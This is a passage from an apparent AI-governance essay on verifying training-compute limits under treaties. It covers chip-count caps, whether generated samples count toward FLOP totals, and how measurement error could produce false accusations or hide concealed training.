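A presumption requires someone to use discretion in weighing the evidence, and companies have to trust that person or be able to appeal. It also works badly when innocence is hard to prove, as it is for a company accused of a second, secret training run. Rival states would have difficulty finding a judge. If the United States presumed that a Chinese model broke a treaty, China could submit its evidence only to its accuser, unless both had already accepted a neutral panel. That panel would need access to secrets on both sides.

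Governments could also limit chips or clusters without defining training. An H100 running at top speed for a year performs about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, so a cluster of no more than 32 such chips physically could not reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 3,200 chips. Inspectors can count chips, much as satellites counted missile launchers.

This would be very expensive, because the limit applies to harmless work too. The limit also requires a definition of a cluster. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, limiting each site would achieve little without also limiting the total or the traffic between sites. Inference-only agreements avoid some of the cost by permitting large sites for approved models. Compute disclosures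 avoid it by requiring information about what the chips were used for, which again requires judgement.

### When both sides are telling the truth

Agreed counting rules matter more when the possible counts are further apart. The company with the loop used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if generation is excluded and 1.26 × 10²⁶ if it is included, a factor of 1.9. The Commission tolerates measurement errors of up to 30%. An error of that size could raise an estimate of the smaller total to 8.6 × 10²⁵ or lower an estimate of the larger one to 8.8 × 10²⁵. The two ranges don't overlap, so more accurate measurement would not resolve the parties' disagreement.

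The gap between the two totals varies by company. For the company that trained on practice solutions, the smaller total is 27% below the larger, which is within the margin. For a company that keeps one attempt in a hundred, the larger total is four times the smaller.

The table applies the factor of 1.9 to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Total without generation (FLOP) | Total with generation (FLOP) | What the parties could dispute |
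|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | Nothing, since both totals are well below the limit |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.26 × 10²⁶ | Whether generation counts |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | The measurement, if generation doesn't count |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Nothing, since both totals are well above the limit |

If the parties agree to leave generation out, a 30% error can change whether a company appears to exceed the limit only if its true total is between 7.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁶. Without an agreement on generation, the lower end of that range falls to 4 × 10²⁵. A company could then honestly believe its total was 40% of the limit and still be accused of exceeding it.

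Such an accusation would look convincing. Suppose one government counts generation and estimates 1.26 × 10²⁶, while the other leaves it out and reports 6.6 × 10²⁵. The estimate is 91% higher than the report. An inspector who expects errors of 30% would suspect concealment, even though both figures are accurate. The dispute over Soviet tests suggests the suspicion could last for years.

Inspectors could also miss real breaches. Once they learn that honestly reported totals can differ by a factor of 1.9, they may stop treating a gap of that size as suspicious. A dishonest company could then hide 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, as much as the entire pre-training run in this example, by describing it as generation.

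Governments could act only when a company is over the limit on every count, even after allowing for error. They would then make hardly any false accusations, but a company could reach 1.43 × 10²⁶ without generation, or 2.7 × 10²⁶ with it, before anyone acted. If they acted whenever any count might exceed the limit, they would catch more cheats but also accuse many honest companies. A wrong accusation would do little harm if the rule only required companies to file a report, but under a treaty it could end the agreement.

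At Ho's best guess, efficiency gains make up for a factor of 1.9 in less than four months. Governments could therefore choose either count without much effect on safety, provided they all chose the same one and fixed it in advance.

If they couldn't agree even on that, they could require separate figures for pre-training, updates, generation and scoring. Each side could then add up the figures it thought relevant, and an honest difference over the definition would no longer look like a false report. Companies would have to reveal more about their methods, and inspectors would still need to check that nobody had reported training as generation.
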